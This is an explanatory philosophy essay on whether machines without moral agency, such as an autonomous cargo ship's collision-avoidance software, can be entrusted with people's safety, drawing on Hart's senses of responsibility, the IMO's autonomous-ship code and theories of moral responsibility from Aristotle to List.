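# Can machines without moral agency be made responsible for human safety?

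## What it means to make a machine responsible for people's safety

People already rely on machines to drive them, help treat their illnesses and pick out military targets. Machines do some of these tasks better than people would. But many people believe that a machine with no sense of right and wrong should not be in charge of anyone's life. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over versions of this claim since at least the 1970s, and much of the argument depends on the meaning of "responsible", a word with several easily confused senses.

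The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated those meanings in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a short story about a sea captain, which Johnson reprints in full in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of his final voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone aboard. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths of many women and children.

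Hart found four senses of responsibility in this story. Role responsibility consists of the duties of a task or post, such as the captain's duty to keep the people on board safe. Causal responsibility means just being a cause of what happened, and it is the only sense in which a storm can be responsible. Liability responsibility means being open to a sanction. Capacity responsibility, which the doctors vouched for, is the ability to understand, reason about and control what one is doing. The moral responsibility in the story's last line counts as liability responsibility under Boxer's labelling, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, because the captain is open to blame as well as to punishment and claims for damages.

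The captain is responsible in all four senses, but people are often responsible in some senses and not others. In Johnson's example, a driver has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and causes a crash, but she may not be to blame for it. Under strict liability, a legal duty to pay for harm even without fault, a company may have to compensate the victims of a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

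### An automated ship in the captain's place

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues apply Hart's senses of responsibility to an imagined accident at sea. An operator controlling a crewless cargo ship from shore sees a collision coming, but the connection drops before the operator can act, and the ship's own collision-avoidance system takes over. It is raining hard, and the poorly maintained cameras are coated with salt. The software fails to classify the other vessel in time, the ships collide, and several of the other vessel's crew die.

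Causal responsibility applies easily to the machine. Porter and colleagues define a cause broadly, as a necessary element in some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Both the software's failure and the owner's neglect of the cameras meet that definition.

Liability does not pass to the machine, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Nobody can sue or prosecute the ship, so claims go to the owner, the manufacturer, the makers of the sensors and software, the communications provider and perhaps the operator. In the imagined case, a lawyer wins a product liability claim against the ship's manufacturer.

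Role responsibility is harder because it combines a task, which is a function somebody has assigned, with a duty, which is an obligation owed to other people. The collision-avoidance system has a task, since engineers built it to avoid collisions, but Porter and colleagues deny that it can have a duty, either moral or legal. Hart's captain had both, so nobody needed to tell them apart. When software does the steering, the duty has to stay with a person or organisation, or nobody has it.

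That leaves capacity, which Porter and colleagues omit from their scheme because they assume that people have it, an assumption no one can make about a machine. They argue that AI systems are not moral agents because such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. Other philosophers point to a lack of consciousness, understanding or reasons of their own. Philosophers disagree widely about which of these abilities an agent needs.

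In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the master, or captain, keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board. The master, possibly in an office on shore, therefore still has the duty when software has the task of steering.

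Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible on paper but lacks the information, time, authority or means to intervene. The MASS Code includes provisions against this, such as a simple and immediately available override, but it does not settle who is liable in civil or criminal law. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds a contradiction in the draft text, which requires human oversight and control of autonomous ships even though their systems by definition run without human interaction. The master's responsibility may mean less in practice as the ship does more by itself.

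### Moral agents and moral patients

A person is morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who sees someone drowning. We are likely to praise her if she rescues the swimmer, and we may blame her if she refuses to help. A wave that washed the swimmer ashore would save the same life but deserve no praise.

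The difference is that the rescuer is a moral agent, a being that can judge what is right and wrong and act on that judgement. In the story, the swimmer is a moral patient, a being that others can wrong and whose interests count for their own sake. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, so we can wrong it but cannot sensibly blame it. Whether people could ever wrong a machine is therefore a separate question from whether a machine could do wrong. In the case of the automated ship, the relevant moral patients are the seafarers in its path, and the dispute is about whether the ship needs to be a moral agent.

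Some philosophers define "moral agent" more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders would count some software as a moral agent, as they would a search-and-rescue dog, because both can be the source of morally significant actions and people can correct both when they behave badly. But Floridi and Sanders do not think that either is morally responsible. Someone who objects to putting software in charge of ships could accept their definition and say that the software is the wrong kind of moral agent, so the choice of definition makes little difference to the objection. On the more usual definition, most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents, although a few think that future ones could be.

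### Using a device and entrusting a machine

Smoke alarms protect sleeping families and lift brakes protect passengers, and nobody asks whether these devices are moral agents. Their designers decided in advance what each device would do, and the device carries out that decision.

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguishes two senses of making a decision, which help describe what changes as machines become more sophisticated. In the narrow sense, making a decision means arriving at one course of action, which a person can do by flipping a coin. In the broad sense, it includes finding out what the options are, weighing them and selecting one on that basis. Moor's example of the broad sense was a checkers program that looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and adjusted its scoring with experience, until it beat a champion. Machine learning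 has made such programs common. Porter and colleagues point out that machine-learning systems reach their goals without a complete set of instructions, so their designers are less certain of what the systems will do.

To entrust a machine, then, is to give it a task on which people's safety depends, without a person approving each decision. The machine has discretion to choose among courses of action in situations that nobody worked through beforehand. Hart noticed something similar about human jobs. A soldier whose officer orders him to pick up one piece of litter has a duty, but we would hardly call it one of his responsibilities. According to Boxer, Hart's best guess was that we keep the word "responsibility" for duties that are fairly complex and need care or attention over a long period. An automated ship's task is closer to a captain's in this respect, while the task of a lift's brakes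 is closer to picking up the litter.

It would be a mistake to think that discretion over lives arrives only when a machine starts to handle ethics. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe four levels, which they take from Moor's later work:

- A plain kettle has ethical significance only because it can burn someone.
- A kettle with a circuit-breaker has safety built into its design.
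- A machine on the next level represents ethical rules and applies them to new situations. An example would be a car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewer.
- A full ethical agent has consciousness, intentionality and free will as well.

The collision-avoidance system on the crewless ship looks for obstacles and adjusts course. It need not represent any ethical rule, but people's lives depend on the courses it selects. A machine can therefore be entrusted with people's safety even if it is far too simple to handle moral questions as such.

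Automation can also remove discretion without giving it to a machine. A police officer may let a speeding driver off with a warning, but a speed camera applies the same rule to everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in such cases responsibility moves from the official on the street to the managers and computer experts who turn the policy into a program. The machine is their tool, and we know roughly whom to ask about the result.

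Moor also distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election. Entrusting a machine with decisions gives it power, but the quality of those decisions depends on its ability. Moor thought that only evidence could establish that ability, task by task. He also thought that delegating the power to decide means delegating control, which is why it matters who can take the power back. Kuflik, in *Computers in control*, argues that people can reasonably defer to a machine that is more reliable than they are, so long as they keep what he calls "background-oversight" responsibility. They must check from time to time that the machine is doing what they authorised it to do, and be ready to revoke its authority if it is not.

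### The argument from moral agency

The best-known version of the case against entrusting machines is a single page, supposedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course. Willison (2025) reproduces it in *A computer can never be held accountable*. The page argues that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable. Its origin is uncertain. Someone reportedly found it among their father's work documents, a flood later destroyed it, and IBM cannot find a copy in its archives.

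Applied to people's safety and set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Keeping people safe is a responsibility.
2. Only a moral agent can bear responsibility.
3. The machine is not a moral agent.
4. So nobody should give the machine the task of keeping people safe, however capable it is.

All three premises sound right individually. But keeping people safe is a responsibility in the role sense, as it was the captain's job, while the claim that only a moral agent can bear responsibility is most convincing in the moral sense, since it is pointless to blame something that cannot tell right from wrong. If "responsibility" changes meaning between these two premises, they show only that the machine is not a fitting target of blame for how it does the job, not that it must not do the job. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, complains that writers on law and morals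 often switch between senses of "responsible" mid-argument without anyone noticing, and the switch is very easy to miss here.

The argument still fails if "responsibility" means role responsibility throughout. If a role is just a task, the second premise is false, because the ship's software has a task and is not a moral agent. If a role is a duty, the second premise may well be true, but it follows only that the machine cannot owe the seafarers anything. A person can owe them the duty while the machine steers, as the IMO's code provides.

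If "responsible" always means morally responsible, the first premise means that keeping people safe requires being open to praise and blame. That is false, because a guard rail keeps people safe and can't be praised or blamed. A more charitable reading is that whoever keeps people safe *ought* to be open to praise and blame for how they do it. That is a serious claim, but it is also most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

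The two remaining readings, causal responsibility and legal liability, are no better. Storms are causally responsible for shipwrecks but are not moral agents. Legal liability does not require moral fault, since a company can owe damages under strict liability even when nobody in it did anything wrong.

The argument needs an extra premise, roughly that *a task that carries moral duties to other people should go only to something that can itself be morally responsible for how it carries out the task.* The conclusion follows if we add this premise and read "responsibility" in the second premise as moral responsibility.

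The extra premise has some merit. Boxer argues that being a moral agent is a kind of role, which every normal adult holds for life and which brings a duty to keep one's actions within the limits of morality. A human captain has that wider duty as well as the narrower duties of the post. Software in the captain's place has the task but not the wider duty. Its absence might matter most in situations that no designer foresaw, where a decent person would see that something was wrong and stop.

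As it stands, though, the premise is too strong. A search-and-rescue dog has some discretion in a task on which lives depend, and nobody thinks it wrong to send one into the rubble. A defender of the premise can reply that the dog's handler is a moral agent. But that reply would also allow a machine with a competent supervisor, so the dispute becomes how close the supervision has to be.

The words "however capable it is" cause a further difficulty. Imagine that human crews lose a hundred passengers a year on some route and an automated ship would lose ten. If we read the premise strictly, we should keep the human crews. Refusing the more capable machine does make sense for some tasks. Kuflik mentions choosing a gift for a friend, which one should do oneself even if a computer would choose better. But much of a gift's value comes from who chose it, while passengers mostly want to arrive alive.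 A more modest premise would treat the machine's lack of moral agency as a *pro tanto* reason against entrusting it with people's safety, meaning a reason that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. This premise is easier to believe, but it no longer supports the original conclusion, because the machine's capability now counts.

Someone judging a real case therefore has five questions to answer, preferably in this order, because an early answer can change a later question or make it unnecessary.

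1. Can the machine itself be morally responsible? If it can, the third premise is false and this objection to entrusting it falls away.
2. Does it protect people better than whoever would otherwise do the job? If it does worse, that is normally reason enough to refuse, and nobody needs a theory of moral agency.
3. If it does better but cannot be responsible, does its lack of morals matter anyway? Here the extra premise, in its strict or its modest form, has to be defended on its merits.
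4. Can the people at risk trust it? They are often not the people who chose the machine, and they may have no way to check its record for themselves.
5. Who answers for the harm when it fails? If no person or company fully does, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

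## The conditions an agent must meet to be morally responsible

Whether a machine can be morally responsible depends on what moral responsibility requires. Philosophers have mostly studied this question in people, by asking when it would be wrong to blame someone who has caused harm. When someone has a good excuse, it is because they lacked something a responsible agent needs.

### Force and ignorance

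In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle pointed out that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, but pardon and sometimes pity them for what they do involuntarily. He thought that force and ignorance could each make an action involuntary. Someone acts under force if the cause lies outside them and they contribute nothing, as when a wind carries them off. Someone acts through ignorance if they do not realise what they are doing, like the man who fired a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked.

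Danger and threats provide only limited excuses. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm would rather keep it, but Aristotle thought this action more voluntary than not, because the captain chooses it to save himself and his crew. He took a similar view of people who act under threats. He thought we may pardon someone who gives way to pressure that nobody could withstand, but that there are some things a person should die rather than do.

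Ignorance excuses a person only when it concerns the circumstances, such as who someone is or what is in a cup. Aristotle thought that ignorance of right and wrong made people wicked and did not excuse them. He also did not excuse ignorance that was the person's own fault. He noted that lawmakers doubled the penalties for drunken offenders because the offenders could have stayed sober. For the same reason, Hart's captain could not excuse himself by saying he was too drunk to notice the storm.

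If force and ignorance excuse people, then a responsible agent must have acted freely and been aware of what they were doing. Philosophers call these the control condition and the knowledge condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), they usually regard each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists a few who disagree, some because they think knowledge is part of control.

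Aristotle saw that moral responsibility requires more than acting without being forced and knowing what one is doing. A toddler who throws a brick at a cat is not being forced, and may know that it is a brick and that the cat is there. Aristotle said that children and animals can act voluntarily but not from choice, by which he meant a desire that comes from deliberation. Many modern philosophers would say that the toddler lacks the ability to make moral judgements. They either add this ability as a third condition or build it into the other two.

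### How much knowledge and control

Imagine that John presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to separate four things that John might have to be aware of before we could blame him:

- what he is doing, since he may have taken the button for a light switch
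- the moral significance of doing it
- its likely consequences
- the alternatives, such as leaving the button alone

Philosophers disagree about how well John must understand the moral significance of pressing the button. Some think he must believe that it is wrong. Others think he only needs to know that it will hurt Mary, which is what makes it wrong, even if he sees nothing wrong with hurting her. Philosophers also disagree about how precisely he must foresee the consequences. Some would require him to foresee a broken arm, while others would require only that he realise somebody might get hurt.

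An agent probably doesn't need knowledge in the strict sense to be morally responsible. In an example from Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead. Dorfman has no good reason to believe that this packet is arsenic, so he does not strictly know it, but he is as much to blame as if he did.

It is harder to decide whether ignorance excuses John when the ignorance is his own fault. Suppose he thought the button was a light switch because he had thrown away the operating instructions unread. Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that we can blame him for his ignorance only if he knew he was doing wrong when he threw them away. If he didn't know, we have to look for an earlier act that he knew was wrong. For many ordinary wrongdoers we may never find one, so if Rosen and Zimmerman are right, we blame people far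 too often.

A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems to be at fault, even if the allergy never came to mind. Some philosophers therefore think a person can be responsible without having the relevant information in mind, as long as it is stored in their memory or they are capable of getting it.

The natural interpretation of control is that a responsible agent could have done something else. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. Jones is thinking of doing something that Black wants him to do. Black can interfere with Jones's thinking and will if Jones shows any sign of backing out. But Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible for what he did.

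Critics ask how Black can tell in advance what Jones will do. If the past and the laws of nature already determine Jones's decision, anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If nothing determines it, he may have had an alternative after all. Frankfurt later replied that his main point was the simpler one that making an action unavoidable is not the same as bringing it about.

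Porter and colleagues claim that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. If Frankfurt is right, the lack of an alternative is not enough to establish this. We would also need to know what produced the action.

### A three-part test

The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes moral judgement a condition of its own. He adapts his test from the work of Philip Pettit, who asked what makes an agent "fit to be held responsible". The agent must have:

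- moral agency, which is the ability to judge what is right and wrong and to respond appropriately to those judgements
- knowledge, meaning the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or at least reasonable access to that information
- control over which of its options it takes

*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) gives a reason for each condition. A hammer has no goals, so it is not a candidate for responsibility. Many animals have goals, but we do not hold them responsible because they cannot judge right and wrong. Holding someone fully responsible would be unjustified if their circumstances prevented them from learning the relevant facts, or if they had no causal control over what they did. List assumes, with little argument, that meeting all three conditions is enough for an agent to be morally responsible.

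The assumption matters because none of the conditions concerns what the agent is made of or whether it has experiences. List discusses consciousness only later, when he asks whether machines could have a stronger moral status of their own. Someone who thinks it makes no sense to blame a thing that has no experiences will find his conditions too easy to meet. Everyone else has to treat the question of which animals, organisations or robots meet them as an empirical one.

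### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Agents can be better or worse at responding to moral judgements, and List's test does not settle how good an agent must be at this to be morally responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza address this question in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most influential account of reasons-responsiveness. An agent is reasons-responsive if it can recognise reasons, including moral ones, and act differently when the reasons differ.

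Fischer and Ravizza agree with Frankfurt that a responsible agent need not have alternatives. They argue that the agent needs "guidance control", which means steering one's own behaviour, whether or not one could have steered it elsewhere. A person under hypnosis lacks guidance control because they would do the same thing whatever reasons there were to act differently.

But Jones would also have done the same thing whatever reasons there were, because Black would have made him. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the mechanism, or process, that actually produced the action, which in Jones's case was his ordinary deliberation. Without Black, that deliberation could have led Jones to decide differently if he had had good enough reasons to.

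The mechanism has to be able to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern. A captain who would turn back for a forecast of strong winds but not for a forecast of a hurricane is sensitive to the weather in a way, but he does not understand how reasons fit together. If strong winds are a good enough reason to turn back, a hurricane must be too. Some of the reasons also have to be moral. A captain who would turn back to save fuel, but could not see danger to the passengers as a reason, would fail this part of the test however well he understood the weather.

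Recognising a reason is different from acting on it. Someone with a severe addiction may see exactly why they should stop and still be unable to. But if responsibility required people to act on every good reason they had, nobody would be to blame for giving in to temptation. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require moderate responsiveness to reasons. Several critics object to how Fischer and Ravizza separate recognising reasons from reacting to them, and others would rather assess the whole person than a mechanism inside them.

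Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's own. If brainwashing had put it there, the person would not be responsible for the results, even if the mechanism responded to reasons very well. They think people make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, which must have happened in the past. Two people with identical abilities today could therefore differ in how responsible they are because their histories differ.

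### Resentment and gratitude

P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, began with how people feel about each other, not with a list of abilities. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I don't resent the accident. Philosophers now call feelings such as resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes. Strawson thought that these feelings respond to the goodwill or ill will people show us, and that in feeling them we demand a certain amount of regard from one another.

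We can talk someone out of resentment in two ways. We can say "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", which suggests that he meant no harm but leaves him a normal member of the moral community. Or we can say "he's only a child", which suggests that resentment is the wrong kind of response to him. Gary Watson later called the first kind of plea an excuse and the second an exemption. Aristotle's force and ignorance are excuses. A defender of the argument from moral agency would say that machines are exempt.

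We take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards those who are exempt. We think about how to manage, treat, train or avoid them. We may fear them or even love them, but we can only pretend to quarrel with them. Strawson noticed that we can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, when we need a rest from the strains of dealing with them.

He was partly reacting to a more practical view of blame. Moritz Schlick had argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is just asking whom it would be useful to punish or reward. That standard is so easy to meet that a trainable dog might meet it. It could also, in exceptional cases, justify blaming people known to be innocent. R. Jay Wallace objects that Schlick's view leaves out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a particular person for something they have done.

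If Strawson's approach means that people are responsible simply because the community resents them, the community could never be mistaken about who is responsible. Yet people get angry even with printers, which are not morally responsible. Wallace answers that the practice of blaming people includes a commitment to fairness, so we can criticise it by its own standards.

Watson gives a further reason why only some things can be proper targets of resentment. Resentment begins to communicate a moral demand, so there is little point in directing it at something that cannot understand the demand. Strawson's approach therefore leads back to much the same ability that List put first, but it also explains why that ability matters, which a set of conditions alone does not.

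### Three kinds of responsibility

Some of these disagreements arise because there is more than one way to be morally responsible. Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in 1996, and David Shoemaker later added answerability. In Shoemaker's version, attributability concerns what an action shows about someone's character. Answerability concerns their judgements about what was worth doing, and means they can fairly be asked to justify what they did. Accountability concerns how much regard they had for other people, and makes resentment and other adverse treatment appropriate.

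Hart's captain was probably responsible in all three ways. People could tell from his drinking what sort of man he was. The passengers' families could fairly ask him why he thought a drink was worth the risk. They could also resent him for caring so little about the people on board and demand that he make amends.

Fairness matters most for accountability, because being the target of blame can hurt. Watson thought that a terrible upbringing might be a reason to withhold this kind of blame from a cruel person, even if the cruelty was truly their own. Attributionists, including T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, reject this. They think that if an action really reflects someone's judgements about what matters, we may hold them accountable for it, however they came to have those judgements. Smith uses the word "answerability" for something close to the attributionist view, which causes some confusion.

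### Young children and people with psychopathy

A four-year-old who pushes another child off a swing acts voluntarily and may expect it to hurt, but cannot yet weigh whether it is wrong the way an adult can. Under every theory above except Schlick's, the child is not fully responsible. None of these theories gives an age at which children become fully responsible, because the relevant abilities develop gradually.

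Parents scold small children even though small children are not fully responsible for what they do. Manuel Vargas argues that our system of praise and blame is justified partly because it helps people become moral agents. If so, it can make sense to treat a child as a little more responsible than they are.

Psychopathy, a personality disorder that typically includes a lack of empathy and remorse, is much more contentious. Someone with psychopathy may be intelligent, know exactly what an action will do to the victim and be able to report that other people consider it wrong. But it is unclear whether this person can treat the victim's suffering as a reason to stop.

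Those who would excuse people with impaired moral understanding often appeal to fairness. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be a sadistic tyrant like his father. JoJo does what he wants and is happy to be the sort of person who wants it. Wolf thinks it may still be unfair to blame him, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. The inability excuses him, not the upbringing itself, so anyone with the same inability from another cause would also be excused.

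In a different argument, Neil Levy and Shoemaker say that an agent can show the kind of disrespect that deserves blame only if it is able to understand the moral rules it is breaking. An agent that cannot understand those rules may, like a shark, fail to respect other people without treating them with contempt.

Attributionists reply that a person who hurts others for fun has judged that their pain does not matter, and can be blamed for that judgement, whereas a shark makes no such judgement. Some add that blame is a form of protest, which a victim may be entitled to make even if the offender will never understand it. Aristotle would presumably have agreed with the attributionists, since he thought that ignorance of right and wrong was no excuse. Critics object that this kind of blame is little more than thinking badly of someone. By 2011 Watson had taken a middle position, that people with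 serious moral impairments can do blameworthy wrongs without being fully accountable for them.

List's test requires moral judgement and the ability to act on it, but not feeling. If someone without empathy can still work out that an action is wrong and refrain from it for that reason, their lack of feeling is no excuse on his test. But if people need moral feelings to make real moral judgements, or to be moved by them, a total lack of feeling excuses a great deal. Whether they do is at least partly a question for psychologists, and the answer could differ from one person to another.

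### People whom others have manipulated

In Alfred Mele's example, Ann acquired her values in the usual way. Neuroscientists then secretly give another woman, Beth, the same values. Beth thinks her new values over and endorses them. She can judge right and wrong as well as Ann can, and nobody is forcing her to do anything now.

Beth seems to pass List's test. List mentions brainwashed people as an example of agents who lack the information to assess their choices, but Beth may have all the information she needs. Mele still thinks her self-government is fake because the neuroscientists imposed her values on her. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition is meant to deal with such cases. It would also apply to machines if, as some people argue, their makers manipulate them by design.

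Michael McKenna describes a harder line, on which Beth may be just as responsible as the rest of us. She got her values in an odd way, but none of us fully controls how we get ours.

Derk Pereboom uses the same similarity to argue in the opposite direction. He describes four cases in which a man called Plum decides to kill a man called White, always by the same process of reasoning:

1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum directly, using something like radio technology.
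2. Neuroscientists have programmed Plum in advance to reason as he does.
3. Plum's society and culture determined his character.
4. Plum is an ordinary human being, in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to change the verdict. It follows that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else if determinism is true. Opponents can reply that something other than determinism, such as the scientists' interference, excuses Plum in the first case. Or they can start with the fourth case, insist that Plum is responsible there, and conclude that he is responsible in the earlier cases too.

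In his Basic Argument, Galen Strawson goes further and does not rely on determinism. He argues that people choose what seems worth choosing to them, so to be ultimately responsible for a choice, they would have to be responsible for the fact that it seems worthwhile. That would require an earlier choice, and so on back to an impossible act of creating themselves.

These arguments may be sound, but they would excuse everybody, so they do not show what is special about Beth. Anyone who wants to excuse Beth while keeping ordinary responsibility needs a condition on an agent's history that Ann's upbringing meets and Beth's history does not. Fischer and Ravizza proposed the best-known condition of this kind, though critics dispute their account of how people take responsibility.

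### Companies

Pettit argues that we should hold companies responsible in their own right, and uses the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very bad safety standards, and one commentator wrote that it was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Yet no court found anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster, because the law required an individual who was liable.

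A company has to meet the conditions for moral responsibility itself. It isn't responsible just because no one else is, since sometimes nobody is responsible. List gives the example of a freak combination of foot traffic in a town centre, which could cause a stampede that injures people even though the pedestrians, the police and the council did nothing wrong. It would be silly to hold the crowd responsible just because no one else is.

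List argues that many companies meet the conditions for moral responsibility. He first asks whether a company is an agent. An agent has something that works as beliefs and something that works as goals, and it can act on the two together. A company's view can differ from the view of most of the people in it, which counts against Anthony Quinton's claim that people who ascribe beliefs to a group are only speaking indirectly about its members.

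Suppose three directors must decide whether a ferry is fit to sail, and they agree that it is fit only if the hull is sound and the crew is trained. The first director thinks the hull is sound but the crew is not trained. The second thinks both are fine. The third thinks the crew is trained but the hull is not sound. If the board votes on each point separately, it finds that the hull is sound and that the crew is trained, each by two to one. The company's position is then that the ferry is fit to sail, although two of its three directors believe it is not.

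To be morally responsible, a company that is an agent must also be able to make moral judgements and act on them. List thinks that well-organised companies can do this through procedures such as compliance departments and ethics committees. We can challenge them with moral reasons and they can reply with reasons of their own, which is what Pettit calls being "conversable". One objection is that the people in the company do all the moral reasoning. List answers that this doesn't matter, so long as the company as a whole responds to moral reasons. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue instead that neither collectives nor robots can be morally responsible.

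List's account also has an uncomfortable implication for the *Herald*. Whether a company is a moral agent depends on how well it is organised, so a company could in principle be too sloppy to be fit to be held responsible for its sloppiness. One possible reply draws on Aristotle, who said that careless people are responsible for having become careless because they let themselves live that way. But this works only if the company was once organised well enough to have done better. List would prefer to prevent the problem by licensing powerful companies only if their organisation makes them fit to be held responsible.

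Companies also raise a problem for the usual views about psychopathy. A company has no feelings of guilt or sympathy, although the people in it do. Anyone who thinks that a complete lack of moral feeling excuses a person has to explain why it does not excuse a company, perhaps by saying that its employees have those feelings on its behalf. If a company can instead be blamed on the basis of its procedures, then a lack of feeling alone does not rule out blaming a machine.

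The table below applies the main conditions to each case, and adds whether resentment would be appropriate.

| Case | Control | Knowledge | Moral judgement, and acting on it | Mechanism is the agent's own | Resentment appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Usually | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young child | Yes, in Aristotle's sense | Partly | Not yet | Still developing | No, or only a little |
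| Person with psychopathy | Usually | Yes for the facts, disputed for the wrongness | Disputed | Usually | Disputed |
| Beth, whose values neuroscientists installed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No for Fischer and Ravizza, but others see no need for this condition | Disputed |
| Company such as the ferry operator | Yes, if it is an agent | Yes, if it has reasonable access to what its staff know | Only with suitable procedures | Disputed, since its abilities come from its members | Disputed |

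## Whether a machine can meet those conditions

If a company can be morally responsible without having feelings of its own, perhaps a machine can too. People who deny this may mean that no machine could ever be morally responsible, in which case they have to name something required for responsibility that engineers could never build. Or they may mean only that no current machine is, which could stop being true within ten years. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. Accommodating philosophers think a machine could be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough, while sceptics think current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. The two camps disagree about whether a moral agent has to be conscious, but someone can think a machine could be a moral agent and still deny that any current machine is one.

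### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders set the lowest bar. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argued that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features we choose to observe. At the chosen level, an agent must be:

- interactive, so that it and its surroundings can affect each other
- autonomous, so that it can change its own state without an outside event directly causing the change
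- adaptable, so that its interactions can change the rules by which it operates

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent that can do moral good or harm is a moral agent. The crewless ship's software reads sensors, moves the rudder, and can revise its plan between readings. If it also learns from its voyages, it meets all three conditions for being an agent. Because its actions can drown people, Floridi and Sanders would then count it as a moral agent, whether or not it has beliefs or feelings.

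An advantage of this view is that we can apply it without observing inner states. *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (Tollon, 2019) defends a similar account partly because we cannot observe inner states even in other people. But we often have good indirect evidence of what people intend, and courts routinely rely on it, so the difficulty of observing inner states is a weak reason to ignore them.

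Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, points out that tornadoes also operate without human help. Floridi and Sanders could answer that tornadoes don't learn. They would find it harder to answer her other objection, that identifying someone as a moral agent just means treating them as a fitting target of praise or blame. Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability, which is being the source of a harm, from responsibility, which they think requires the right intentions. If Véliz is right, they have shown only that software can be a source of harm that we should watch and correct.

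Deborah Johnson gave a different reply in *Computer Systems* (2006). She agreed that computers are not morally neutral, because their designers build purposes into them. But she argued that an action must come from an agent's own intention to act, which depends on the agent's freedom. Computers, she said, have no such intentions. The ship's software avoids collisions because engineers designed it to and an owner switched it on. Johnson therefore called computers "moral entities" but not moral agents.

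Johnson's argument depends on what it takes to have an intention of one's own. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, lists Johnson among the sceptics who seem to presuppose consciousness without saying so. If having an intention means having a goal and a plan that guide one's actions, a machine might have intentions. A goal that came from somebody else can still be the agent's own, since children get many of their goals from their parents.

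### List's tests for free will

Porter and colleagues said that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, disputes the idea that this follows from how computers work. He thinks a machine has free will if it passes three tests, which he also applies to people:

- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of something that works as beliefs and desires.
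- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does.

To test whether a system is an intentional agent, we ask whether we can explain it well without treating it as one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that being an agent just meant being usefully predictable in terms of beliefs and desires. List treats such predictability only as evidence of agency. He also cites a 2023 experiment in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models had learned representations of places and dates that stayed stable when the wording of the prompt changed. This suggests that the models contain something like a map of the world, but it doesn't show that they have goals.

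The condition of alternative possibilities looks harder for a computer to meet, because the exact state of its circuits may determine what it does next. List replies that this is true only when we describe the computer circuit by circuit. Many circuit states fit the same description of the system's goals and information, and these states can lead to different actions, so more than one action is possible at that level of description. Likewise, a description of what a person believes and wants leaves several actions possible, even if a full description of their neurons leaves only one.

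This argument depends on the test of intentional agency. A rolled die also has six possible results if we ignore the exact physics, and it doesn't choose any of them. List can answer that we have no reason to explain a die as an agent.

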